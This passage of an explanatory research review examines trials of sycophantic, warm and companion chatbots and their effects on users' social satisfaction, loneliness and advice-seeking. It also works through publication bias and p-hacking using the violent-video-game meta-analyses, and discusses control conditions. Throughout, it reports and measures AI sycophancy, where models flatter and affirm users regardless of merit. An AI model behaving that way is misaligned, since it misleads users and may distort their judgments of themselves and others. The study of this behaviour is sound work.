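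Both methods are legitimate, and an average over three weeks arguably measures satisfaction better. But the second *d* isn't strictly comparable with one from an experiment that asked people once. The example's numbers are invented, so they don't give the correct figure for satisfaction, but they suggest that the choice of method makes a modest difference.

### Does feeling understood explain the drop in satisfaction?

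People who used the neutral AI felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI. Among those who used the sycophantic AI, the gap was 0.13 points. Ibrahim and colleagues estimated that this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. They used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the remainder.

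The gap explains 0.08 of the 0.19 points. The remaining 0.11 is larger, and although it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13), that doesn't mean it was zero.

A more serious problem is that the experiment randomised which AI people talked to, but not how understood they felt. If a man's wife is distracted and short with him for a fortnight, her mood could make him feel less understood by people, which narrows the gap between them and his AI, and also make him less satisfied with his social life. Enough cases like his would link a narrow gap to low satisfaction even if the AI affected neither. The analysis is especially open to this because the gap depends partly on a judgment about other people.

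The same team's analysis of the preference for AI advice shows another limit of the method. Feeling understood by the AI accounted for 59% of that effect, the helpfulness of the conversations for 48% and good mood for 34%. These add up to 141%, so they overlap. People who feel understood also tend to find a conversation helpful and leave it in a good mood, and the analysis can't show which of these matters.

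To test the explanation, researchers could vary the feeling by randomly assigning people to one of two AIs that agree equally often. One would show a detailed grasp of the user's situation, and the other would offer generic praise. If the comparison account is right, satisfaction with friends should fall more among people who use the first.

### A companion chatbot compared with word games

Guingrich and Graziano asked whether using a companion chatbot affects people's social lives. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent screenshots as proof and did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week. The analysis covered the 155 who finished, 78 in the Replika group and 77 in the games group.

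The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or on an 18-item scale of social health, which covers areas such as friendships, family relationships and belonging. They also did not differ in how much they thought their daily task had helped or harmed their relationships.

It is tempting to set this against the drop in satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found, but the study was too small for that. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the smallest *d* that a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting is approximately

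*d* = 2.8 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂).

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the number of standard errors a result needs to reach significance, and 0.84, the extra margin needed for four in five studies to reach it. For groups of 78 and 77, the square root is 0.161 and *d* is 0.45. Even if all 183 people had finished, *d* would have been 0.41.

If the true effect were 0.20, a study with 155 people would detect it only about 24% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 390 people per group. The null result is therefore evidence against a large effect on social health, but it provides almost no evidence about a small one. Replika also differs from word games in many ways besides agreeing with people, so even a clear effect would not have shown that sycophancy caused it.

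The chatbot users did report a greater wish than the word-game players for someone to talk to, for support and for company on days 7 and 14. On day 7 they averaged 1.95 out of 5, compared with 1.46 for the word-game players. The difference was gone by day 21. If Guingrich and Graziano compared all five of their measures at every survey, they made 18 comparisons, and about one of those would be significant by chance alone. The result is also hard to interpret, because chatting may have made people want more company, which would be good news, or left them feeling that they lacked it.

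People who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had affected their relationships more, and mostly for the better. But this was a correlation among users, and a weaker one appeared among people who played word games, so some participants may give high ratings to whatever they are asked about. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike did not score differently on the social health scale.

Replika was not especially hard to give up, either. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users said they had kept chatting with it, while 62% of the word-game players said they had kept playing.

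### A friendlier AI and loneliness

A much larger trial gives a more informative null result. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the internal workings of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Replies from the warmer versions included jokes, expressions of feeling and interest in getting closer to the user.

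The trial measured social health by combining scales of loneliness and social connectedness. People who used the relationship-seeking versions scored 0.04 standard deviations better than those who used the relationship-avoiding ones, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10. This interval practically rules out harm to social health as large as the harm to satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found. The estimate is so precise partly because Kirk and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting score, which removed much of the variation between people.

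The findings of both trials can still be true, because the treatments and outcomes differed. Warmth is not the same as sycophancy, since a warm AI can disagree with its user. And someone may find her friends a little less satisfying without feeling lonelier or losing touch with them. But if an agreeable AI seriously damaged people's relationships within a month, it would be surprising if a warm one had no detectable effect on loneliness.

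Kirk and colleagues did find changes in what people wanted from AI. Users of the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when their conversations ended, and their desire for future AI companionship was 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale, even as the novelty wore off. They found their AI 11 points more engaging than the other group did in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

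They also felt less connected to the AI and less understood by it as the weeks passed, as did users of the colder versions. But in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of both the sycophantic and the neutral AI came to feel slightly more understood. Kirk and colleagues had half their participants discuss politics and asked a broader question, which may explain the difference. The difference matters for the comparison account, because an AI that seems less understanding each week should eventually stop making friends look bad by comparison.

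### Does using AI more mean seeing people less?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that looks like displacement. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each pairing a format (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen).

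Across all nine conditions, people ended the month slightly less lonely but socialising slightly less. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it. Fang and colleagues say holidays or the season could explain both changes.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, and individual averages ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and the topic but let participants decide how long to chat, so this association doesn't show that longer use caused the loneliness. A student whose flatmates go home for a fortnight, for example, will see fewer people and may chat with an AI more as a result.

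Fang and colleagues adjusted for how much people socialised at the start of the month, but this can't correct for something that happened in week two. This problem is greater in surveys of people who sought out companion chatbots. One such survey, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), links sustained companionship with AI to less human contact and, through that, to lower well-being.

The random assignment affected how long people talked, with those given the engaging voice averaging 6.2 minutes a day and those given text 4.4. In principle, researchers could use this difference to estimate the effect of extra minutes, but the engaging voice also differed from text in tone and content, which could have effects of their own. When Fang and colleagues adjusted for minutes of use, people with the engaging voice socialised slightly more than those with text, though the difference was not statistically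 significant (*p* = 0.09). The adjustment also means that this comparison is no longer purely random, because the voice itself influenced how many minutes people used.

Guingrich and Graziano describe a smaller trial, by Chandra and colleagues, with a more useful comparison group. For five weeks, 89 people talked to an AI daily about social and emotional matters, while 60 others used AI and the internet as they normally would. The daily users became more attached to the AI. They also said they liked spending time with other people, and said so more strongly as the weeks went by.

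### Taking advice from an AI

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring social expectations by asking how comfortable people felt seeking advice from other humans. The Google DeepMind team had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days. One version of the AI had no information about the user, another received summaries of their earlier conversations, and another received a profile based on a long survey.

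After the five days, people who had used either the AI without personal information or the one with memory felt less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than before. This fits the carry-over that critics of agreeable AI fear, but the trial had no group without AI, so something else may have caused the drop. For example, answering questions about difficult relationships for five days might make anyone warier of discussing them with a friend.

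The comparison between versions, however, was randomized. Compared with people whose AI knew nothing about them, those whose AI had the survey profile ended up more comfortable asking experts (*d* = 0.29) and perhaps friends (*d* = 0.25, not significant after correction). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI working from a file of personal data seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person, but they did not test this explanation.

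Akbulut and colleagues calculated *d* in yet another way, dividing by the residual standard deviation, which is the variation left after the statistical model accounts for other things, such as people's answers before the study. If those earlier answers explain half the variance, the residual standard deviation is 71% of the ordinary one, and a *d* of 0.20 becomes 0.28. A reader who compares these trials by *d* alone could therefore conclude that one of two identical effects is larger.

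They also planned their sample around a smallest effect of interest of 0.30, below which even a real effect would not matter for their question. By that standard, the drop in satisfaction after three weeks of using sycophantic AI would be too small to matter. Researchers who care about effects across hundreds of millions of users may reasonably choose a lower threshold.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,302 British adults to one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, either about a problem with their health, career or relationships, or about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. So did 59.5% of those who had only talked about hobbies, which makes the first figure less striking. Participants may also have given the answer they thought the researchers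 wanted.

People who talked about their problems felt slightly worse at the time than people who talked about hobbies, but the two groups did not differ in well-being at the follow-up. Each person had only one conversation, so the trial shows whether a single conversation has lasting effects, not what weeks of use do. The researchers did not ask what participants expected of their friends.

The trial makes it more plausible that advice affects relationships directly, since many people say they act on it. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to report following the AI's advice when the AI had flattered them more. But the researchers did not vary the flattery, and their overall measure of sycophancy was not linked to whether people reported following the advice.

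### An AI that sends people to each other

One trial found a social benefit. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited 486 American students, gave some of them an app called Flourish for six weeks, and put the rest on a waiting list. The app's chatbot talks to users about their feelings and then suggests activities, such as complimenting someone or having a meaningful conversation. Loneliness fell in both groups, but slightly faster among students with the app, whose sense of belonging also increased.

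This is only weak evidence that an AI can help people's relationships if it encourages contact with others. Students on the waiting list knew that they had received nothing, and those with the app may have reported improvements because they expected some. Six outcomes improved significantly, but their *p*-values were all between 0.02 and 0.05, so a slightly different sample could easily have changed which outcomes were significant. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and another holds shares in it.

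The trial also can't show whether agreement helps or harms. A chatbot can validate a student's feelings and then suggest that she talk to her flatmate, whereas the sycophantic AI in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues gave more self-focused advice. Researchers would have to vary the validation and the advice separately to find out which matters.

None of these trials put participants into a real disagreement with another person, so they don't measure how well people tolerate disagreement or handle conflict. The table lists the outcomes most relevant to relationships with other people, or well-being where the researchers measured nothing more relevant.

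| Trial | Duration | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people | 3 weeks, 12 conversations | Sycophantic or neutral AI | Satisfaction with social interactions | Lower with sycophantic AI, *d* = 0.20 (exploratory) |
| Same trial | Same | Same | Feeling understood by people; time with others | No significant difference, *d* = −0.08 and −0.03 |
| Guingrich and Graziano, 155 analysed | 3 weeks, daily | Replika or word games | Social health and loneliness | No significant difference, but 80% power only for *d* of about 0.45 |
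| Kirk and colleagues, 2,028 people | 4 weeks, every weekday | Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding AI | Loneliness and social connectedness combined | No significant difference, 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |
| Fang and colleagues, 981 people | 4 weeks, daily | Text or voice, and three kinds of topic | Socialising with people | Lower among heavier users, who chose their own amount of use |
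| Akbulut and colleagues, 992 people | 5 days, daily | AI with or without personal information | Comfort asking people for advice | Fell in two of three groups, with no group without AI |
| Luettgau and colleagues, 2,302 people | One conversation, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | Personal advice or talk about hobbies | Well-being | No lasting difference |
| Cachia and colleagues, 486 people | 6 weeks | Well-being app or waiting list | Loneliness and belonging | Slightly better with the app |

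## How did research on violent video games come to overstate its effects?

In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people were less satisfied with their social lives after three weeks with a sycophantic AI (*d* = 0.20). Psychologists once reported an effect about twice that size for violent video games, based on many experiments instead of one. Critics now think much of that effect came from how researchers and journals selected results.

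In a typical experiment, students briefly played a violent or a non-violent game. They then had a chance to do something mildly unpleasant to a stranger, such as putting hot sauce on the stranger's food or setting the volume of a noise blast. Researchers could score the noise-blast measure in many ways.

Anderson and colleagues (2010), in *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior*, combined such experiments in a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the larger ones. In the better experiments, the average effect on aggressive behaviour was *r* = .21, or a *d* of about 0.43. They reported little sign of selection bias, the distortion that arises because striking or significant results are more likely to be published than null ones. The psychologist Rowell Huesmann, a supporter, wrote that the work nailed the coffin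 shut on doubts about the effect.

Anderson and colleagues' best argument was that different kinds of study agreed. Experiments assign games at random but last only minutes, while surveys cover years of play but can't easily rule out that aggressive people choose violent games. Anderson and colleagues found effects in both, and in studies that followed players over time. They also found larger effects in the better experiments, which makes sense if the effect is real and careless methods make it look smaller.

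Ferguson and Kilburn (2010), in *Much Ado About Nothing*, objected that other recent meta-analyses had looked at the outcomes closest to serious violence and found little effect. They also suspected that null results were missing. Calculating the average effect when only significant results survive shows how much that could matter.

### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

Suppose many teams run the same experiment with *n* people in each of two groups, and the true effect is *δ*, measured as Cohen's *d*. Each team's estimate will differ from *δ* by chance. The typical size of that difference is the standard error, *s*, which is about √(2/*n*) for small effects.

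To be significant, a positive estimate must exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 1.96 × √(2/*n*), where *n* is the number of people in each group. With 50 people in each group, that is 0.39. If the true effect is 0.10, any significant positive estimate from a study of this size will be at least 3.9 times the true effect, even if the researchers are honest.

The average estimate among those that clear the bar is

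*δ* + *s* × φ(*a*)/(1 − Φ(*a*)), where *a* = 1.96 − *δ*/*s*.

Here φ(*a*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *a*, and 1 − Φ(*a*) is the area under the curve to the right of *a*, which is also the chance of getting a significant positive result. The term added to *δ* is always positive, so the significant positive estimates are too high on average at any sample size. In large studies the excess is small, because *s* is small and nearly every estimate is significant.

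The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues had about 340 people in each group, so *s* is about 0.077 and the bar for significance is 0.15. If the true effect is 0.10, then *a* is 0.66 and the chance of a significant positive result is about 26%. The added term is 0.096, so the significant estimates average about 0.20, twice the true effect. The table gives the same calculation for other group sizes, with a true *d* of 0.10.

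| People per group | Smallest significant *d* | Chance of a significant positive result | Average significant positive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 | 7% | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 11% | 0.34 |
| 340 | 0.15 | 26% | 0.20 |
| 1,600 | 0.07 | 81% | 0.11 |

A meta-analysis doesn't remove this error. If every study in it overstates the effect, so does the average, and adding more such studies only narrows the margin of error around an estimate that is too high.

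### Looking for the missing studies

In *Overstated evidence for short-term effects of violent games on affect and behavior*, Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder (2017) reanalysed the studies that Anderson and colleagues had collected. Their reanalysis used several methods that try to infer missing results from the published ones.

The simplest check for publication bias is the funnel plot. Each study is a dot, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical one. Large studies cluster near the top and small ones scatter more widely below, so the dots should form a symmetrical funnel around the true effect. If small studies with null results go unpublished, one side of the base is empty and the remaining small studies show larger effects on average than the large ones.

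Eight experiments in the meta-analysis's data illustrate this. All measured aggressive behaviour and got the top rating for quality, and most came from Anderson's own group.

| Participants | Correlation found | Smallest correlation that would be significant |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | .24 | .21 |
| 90 | .27 | .21 |
| 103 | .24 | .19 |
| 148 | .17 | .16 |
| 161 | .17 | .15 |
| 196 | .16 | .14 |
| 204 | .19 | .14 |
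| 354 | .11 | .10 |

Every result exceeds the threshold for statistical significance by less than .07. The threshold is lower in larger studies, and the effects are mostly smaller there too. Eight experiments, mainly from one group, can't represent the whole literature, but Hilgard and colleagues found similar signs in the experiments on aggressive behaviour as a whole. Effects shrank as samples grew, and unusually many *p*-values lay between .01 and .05.

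A funnel plot can be lopsided for reasons other than bias. Researchers who expect a weak effect may recruit more people, and a small laboratory study may be able to give its participants a stronger treatment than a large online study can. The plot shows that the results of small studies differ from those of large ones, but it can't show why.

When Hilgard and colleagues kept only the experiments rated best for their methods, nearly all the non-significant results dropped out and the funnel plot became starkly lopsided. After they corrected for bias, the effects in these experiments were no larger than in the others. Anderson and colleagues had taken the larger uncorrected effects as a sign that good methods reveal the effect more clearly. Hilgard and colleagues suggest that the rating may instead have favoured experiments that found a significant effect. This could happen without bad faith,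 since it is easier to find fault with the method of an experiment that found no effect.

**Trim-and-fill**, the method Anderson and colleagues had relied on, is meant to correct for asymmetry in the funnel plot. It removes the most extreme small studies from the crowded side until the plot is symmetrical, then estimates the centre from the studies that remain. It then puts the removed studies back, adds an invented mirror image of each around that centre, and recalculates the average. This lowered the estimated effect on aggressive behaviour only from .21 to .18.

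In simulations, trim-and-fill usually corrects too little for publication bias. It adds strongly negative results to mirror the most extreme positive ones. But when journals prefer significant results, the missing studies are mostly those with estimates near zero.

**PET and PEESE** are regressions on precision. Both draw a line through the funnel and read off the effect that a perfectly precise study, with a standard error (SE) of zero, would have found. PET (the precision-effect test) uses a straight line, and PEESE (the precision-effect estimate with standard errors) uses the square of the standard error:

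PET: effect = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × SE

PEESE: effect = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × SE²

In each case *b*₀ is the corrected estimate. To see why there are two versions, imagine a literature with one study of each size in the earlier table, in which only significant positive results get published and each study reports the average significant estimate for its size. A regression that weights the studies by their precision gives these answers:

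| True *d* | Average of published studies | PET | PEESE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

When the true effect is zero, *a* is 1.96 at every sample size, so the average significant estimate is always 2.34 times the standard error. Plotted against the standard error, these averages form a straight line through zero, so PET correctly gives an estimate of exactly zero. When there is a real effect, large studies need little upward error to get published, so the line curves and PET underestimates the effect. PEESE allows for the curve but finds an effect when there is none.

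Analysts therefore often combine the two, starting with PET and switching to PEESE if PET finds a significant effect. But PET often misses a real effect, and the combined method then keeps PET's estimate, which is too low.

**P-curve** uses only the significant results and is based on how their *p*-values are spread. If there is no effect, all *p*-values are equally likely, so a fifth of the significant ones should be below .01. If there is a real effect and the studies have 80% power, about three quarters should be. The method estimates the effect size that best explains the observed spread.

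For the best-rated experiments on aggressive behaviour, the curve was roughly flat, and the estimate fell from .21 to .08. A flat curve suggests either that there is no effect, or that there is one and researchers had pushed their *p*-values below .05. This practice is called *p*-hacking. A researcher can do it by, for example, dropping participants whose data don't fit the hypothesis, or by rerunning the test after every few new participants and stopping when the result is significant.

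*Modelling publication bias and p-hacking* (Moss and De Bin, 2019) explains the difference between the two with a pair of characters. Alice is an editor who accepts studies with a probability that depends on their *p*-values, and the studies she rejects are never published. She is more likely to accept studies of large true effects, so her journal overrepresents them. Bob is a researcher who can get any study to his chosen significance level, whatever the true effect is. A method designed for Alice's behavior can give wrong results when applied to Bob's, and vice versa. In particular, results that Bob has pushed to just below .05 flatten the *p*-curve and can make a real effect look smaller than it is.

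Across all their methods, Hilgard and colleagues put the short-term effect on aggressive behaviour at .15 at most, and possibly as low as .02 (a *d* of about 0.30 and 0.04, respectively). The evidence for an effect on aggressive feelings also shrank considerably. Correlations from one-time surveys seemed largely free of selection bias, but such surveys can't show that games caused the aggression. Long-term surveys of players have other problems.

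### How many people an experiment needs

Hilgard calculated that an experiment needs about 140 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .21, but about 960 for one of .08. Four out of five of the best-rated experiments had fewer than 140. If the true correlation is .08, nearly all of them were far too small, and those that found significant effects must have overestimated their size.

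The numbers follow from the power formula applied earlier to the Replika trial. With *n* people in each of two groups, solving it for *n* gives 15.7/*d*², so

*n* per group ≈ 16/*d*².

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting a *d* of 0.43 takes fewer than 90 people per group, a *d* of 0.20 takes 400 and a *d* of 0.10 takes 1,600. Hilgard's totals are somewhat lower than the rule gives because he assumed a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction only. With the usual two-tailed test, his totals would be about 170 and 1,220.

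The rule applies to a simple comparison of two averages. If researchers also measure the outcome before the experiment, and the two measurements correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first measurement roughly halves the number of participants needed.

### How much of the effect was left?

Kepes, Bushman and Anderson, two of whom had worked on the original meta-analysis, replied to the critics in *Violent Video Game Effects Remain a Societal Concern*. They accepted that selective publishing had damaged the field's knowledge, but argued that the overstatement was modest. They removed outliers, tried another version of trim-and-fill, averaged the five most precise studies and applied a selection model, which gives more weight to the kinds of result that are likely to have gone unpublished. Many of the resulting estimates were close to the original. They thought psychologists could still learn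 something from the remaining laboratory effect about whether violent games can cause aggression.

Their best point is that no single correction deserves much trust. Choosing the method that reduces the effect most is also a kind of selection, and PET is known to underestimate real effects.

But agreement between methods is reassuring only if the methods err in different directions, and several of theirs err in the same direction, by leaving the estimate too high. Trim-and-fill corrects too little. The most precise studies can also be inflated. In the earlier table, with 340 people per group and a true *d* of 0.10, the significant estimates are still double the true effect. They also assumed the publication probabilities in their selection model in advance, so it would correct too little if the real selection was harsher. Hilgard's side therefore has the stronger case that the original figure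 was badly inflated, though neither side can say where between .02 and .15 the true effect lies. Other researchers later tried to reconcile the rival meta-analyses by looking at how much effects varied between studies.

Corrections can differ widely, as research on the benefits of games shows. *Overestimation of Action-Game Training Effects* (Hilgard, Sala and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed a meta-analysis that had concluded that action games improve attention and other mental abilities. It expressed effects as Hedges' *g*, which is nearly the same as *d*.

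| Method | Estimated benefit (*g*) |
|---|---|
| No correction, depending on how they combined outcomes | 0.34 to 0.49 |
| Trim-and-fill | 0.28 |
| Selection model | 0.16 |
| *P*-uniform, a close relative of *p*-curve | 0.11 |
| PEESE | −0.53 |
| PET | −1.69 |

The PET estimate of −1.69 would mean that action games do enormous harm to the mind, which nobody believes. The original team had dismissed PET and PEESE for this reason and kept the trim-and-fill estimate. Hilgard, Sala and colleagues agree that −1.69 is unlikely to be the true effect, but point out that PET tends to produce such estimates when null results go unpublished and studies also use questionable research practices. The estimate is therefore a good reason to distrust the uncorrected average, even though it is useless as a measure of the effect.

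*P*-uniform had a different weakness. It needs one result from each study, but most studies had reported several. Trying every combination would have taken more than 1.5 billion analyses, so the researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random. The resulting interval ran from −0.78 to 0.69, which is too wide to show even the direction of the effect.

One laboratory reported an average benefit of 0.92, against 0.22 for all the others. Adjusting for the link between small samples and large effects reduced the gap from 0.72 to 0.20, which was no longer significant. The laboratory had also published different outcomes from the same or overlapping participants in several papers without saying that the papers shared participants, which can make a chance result in one sample look like repeated success.

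New data can test whether a statistical correction is right. In research on whether self-control runs out with use, the average effect was a *d* of 0.62 before correction and about zero after correction with PET-PEESE. A later replication, run to a common plan in many laboratories, agreed with the corrected estimate. In earlier experiments on violent games, it was often unclear whether players were affected by the violence or by the frustration and competition that came with it. Hilgard, Engelhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Null effects of game violence, game difficulty, and 2D:4D digit ratio*, varied how violent and how difficult a game was, and found no effect of either on aggressive behaviour. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Study Finds No Evidence That More Violent, Difficult Video Games Spur Aggression*, they concluded that researchers may need to reconsider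 whether violent games are a useful way to study aggression. One null result can't exclude an effect as small as .02, but it fits the lower estimates better than the original .21.

Outside researchers have also checked individual studies. Hilgard used a method called maximal positive controls to question a 2013 experiment by Hasan and colleagues. The method tests how large an effect can get when the difference between conditions is as blatant as possible, and an experiment with a subtler treatment shouldn't find a larger one. Bushman, Hasan and Bègue replied in *Applied to video game violence, maximal positive controls is far from even a minimal demonstration* (2022) that Hilgard had applied the method badly, partly because his participants watched a film of someone playing, while theirs had played the game themselves.

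### Are the AI experiments safer?

The main experiments on sycophantic AI are much larger than most of the experiments on violent games, and the researchers preregistered their main hypotheses and analyses. Cheng and colleagues' live study had 800 people, with 400 in each group. At that size, a true effect of 0.26 on willingness to repair a relationship would nearly always reach significance, and selecting only significant results would inflate the estimate by only about 3%. Chance and selective publication are therefore unlikely to explain the result, though it may have other flaws.

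Researchers have also published null results, including those of Ibrahim and colleagues on blame and of Kirk and colleagues on loneliness.

The smaller effects are more likely to be overstated. The drop of 0.20 in satisfaction is about what we would expect to see if the true drop were 0.10 and only significant results were reported. If the true drop were 0.20, about 74% of such trials would reach significance, and the significant estimates would average 0.23. We can't tell from one trial which of these is the case.

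Ibrahim and colleagues also reported their null outcomes, but readers can select results just as journals do. The paper's title says that sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel "more effortful and less satisfying". The evidence for "more effortful" comes from a single conversation, and the evidence for "less satisfying" comes from an exploratory outcome. The title leaves out the preference for AI advice, the only primary outcome that clearly changed. Preregistration lets readers see this, but people may still remember and cite the most striking result.

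Chance alone still doesn't explain the whole pattern very well. In the earlier comparison of the sycophantic and neutral groups, two of the seven outcomes were significant. If all seven true effects were zero and the outcomes were independent, at least one would be significant about 30% of the time, but two or more only about 4% of the time. The outcomes aren't independent, and the team measured others too, so the real chance of two or more is probably higher than 4%.

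Preregistration also doesn't make anyone publish a null result. Suppose a team runs the trial with 340 people per group, the true effect is 0.10, and the team doesn't publish if the result isn't significant. If it is willing to run the trial up to three times, its chance of getting a significant positive result rises from 26% to 59%. Even if each attempt followed its registered plan exactly, the published estimate would be about twice the true effect on average.

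Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026) model this problem mathematically in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* They call discarding a study and repeating it "fast" *p*-hacking, because each attempt can change the *p*-value a lot. "Slow" *p*-hacking means making many small changes to the analysis, such as moving the cutoff for outliers. In their model, fast *p*-hacking always worsens the exaggeration caused by selective publication. Slow *p*-hacking worsens it when journals select weakly, but can reduce it when they select strongly.

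Slow *p*-hacking can reduce the bias from selective publication because it adds studies that only just reach significance. If journals print almost nothing but significant results, the studies published without *p*-hacking are those whose estimates happened to be large, and the barely significant ones pull the published average down. When Cai and colleagues fitted the model to research on behavioural nudges, they found that *p*-hacking may have removed as much as 54% of the bias from selective publication. In research on development aid and economic growth, it had increased the bias by 27%. They don't recommend *p*-hacking, which also produces more false positives.

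Preregistration mainly prevents researchers from adjusting their analyses after seeing the data. A field that preregisters everything but still prefers to publish significant results could therefore go on exaggerating its effects, and might exaggerate them more if that preference is strong. It would help if journals committed to publishing a study before anyone had seen its data. Some already do this by reviewing the study's plan and accepting the paper whatever it finds.

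Nobody can yet check research on sycophantic AI with a funnel plot or a *p*-curve, because these need many studies of the same question, and only one trial has varied sycophancy over several weeks. The teams behind the main experiments overlap, so a replication by a separate team would be more useful than another study from either of them. To detect a *d* of 0.10 in satisfaction with 80% power, that team would need about 3,200 people in total for just the sycophantic and neutral groups, or roughly half as many if it could adjust for a good baseline measure of satisfaction.

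## What should a sycophantic AI be compared with?

A larger trial would measure the difference between two groups more precisely, but what that difference means depends on what the second group did. Researchers can only compare people who used a sycophantic AI with people who used something else, and the measured effect of sycophancy can be smaller or larger depending on what the second group used.

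In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the alternative was an AI that disapproved of what the user had done. Let *S*, *N* and *D* be people's average ratings after a sycophantic, a neutral and a disapproving AI. Then

*S* − *D* = (*S* − *N*) + (*N* − *D*).

The first bracket is the effect of affirmation and the second is the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues measured only their sum, a gap of 1.03 points in how strongly people felt they were in the right. The disapproving group averaged about 4.2 out of 7. If a neutral group had averaged 4.3, affirmation would explain nearly all of the gap. If it had averaged 5.1, criticism would explain nearly all of it.

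They left out a neutral condition because people tended to read "neutral" replies as approval. In an example from Stanford University, a user who had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed asked a model whether this was wrong. The model answered that the user's actions, "while unconventional," seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. The reply sounds detached and never says the user was right, but hardly anyone would take it as criticism.

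This is a reason to build a better neutral version, but even an imperfect one would have helped. If people take the neutral version as mild approval, *S* − *N* understates the effect of affirmation, so a clear difference would still be evidence of that effect.

The best comparison also depends on who is asking. The sycophantic AI in the live experiment endorsed users about as often as leading commercial assistants did. The experiment therefore estimates roughly what would happen if people switched from such an assistant to one that always took the other side, which no company is likely to sell. A developer considering whether to make an assistant less agreeable needs to compare the current version with the proposed one. Parents wondering whether their daughter should take her problems to an AI need a comparison with no AI, or with a friend.

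### Building a neutral AI

Ibrahim and colleagues built a neutral AI in two stages to isolate the effect of affirmation. GPT-4o first answered the user without an instruction about whose side to take. Since language models tend to agree with users even without one, a second call to the model removed any validating or affirming language. The challenging AI used the neutral AI's instructions plus a hidden exchange, inserted into the conversation, in which a user asked the model to point out contradictions and flaws in reasoning.

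All three versions had the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style. The researchers tested the versions before the studies, had a language model judge a sample of the conversations, and asked participants how much their AI had validated and challenged them.

This is a clear improvement on having no neutral condition, but the second stage may remove too little or too much. An AI can side with a woman by never mentioning how her brother sees their quarrel, and deleting the praise won't add his view. Deleting a sympathetic opening may also make a reply shorter and colder, so the two versions differ in more than agreement.

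Few people use a carefully neutral AI. Hall and Hart found that an ordinary chatbot affected people much as a validating one did, so the difference in effect between a sycophantic AI and a neutral one may be larger than the difference between a sycophantic AI and whatever people would otherwise have used.

### Did satisfaction fall or rise?

In the three-week trial, satisfaction with social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 with the sycophantic AI and 5.70 with the neutral one. The paper's title implies that satisfaction fell, but these averages have several possible explanations, depending on how satisfied people would have been without AI. The first column of this table is hypothetical.

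| Average without AI | Effect of the sycophantic AI | Effect of the neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5.85 | −0.34 | −0.15 |
| 5.70 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 5.60 | −0.09 | +0.10 |
| 5.51 | 0 | +0.19 |

Two findings give some support to the last row. The neutral AI gave more prosocial advice than the sycophantic one, and people who followed that advice may have got on better with their friends. People who used the neutral AI also felt less understood by it than by other people. If an understanding AI makes friends look worse, as in the comparison account, one that understands less might make an understanding friend look better.

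The trial included a group without AI, which could in principle settle the question. But the main article doesn't compare that group's satisfaction with the other groups', and the data to do so may not exist. People without AI filled in surveys only at the start and the end, whereas the article lists satisfaction among the things the researchers measured during the three weeks. Three of the primary outcomes (feeling understood by people, intellectual humility and self-enhancement) can be compared with the group without AI, because everyone answered those questions at the start and the end. For these too, the main article gives only the difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups.

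Even a clear difference from the no-AI group would be hard to interpret, because that group had no task between its two surveys. Everyone else had 12 conversations about their own questionable choices and kept answering questions about their social lives. Thinking about those choices for three weeks could make people less satisfied even without an AI.

A better control group would write about the same problems for the same length of time, without an AI, and answer the same weekly questions. The difference between that group and the group using the sycophantic AI would show what the AI's replies added. If the study also kept the group with no task, comparing it with the writing group would show the effect of writing.

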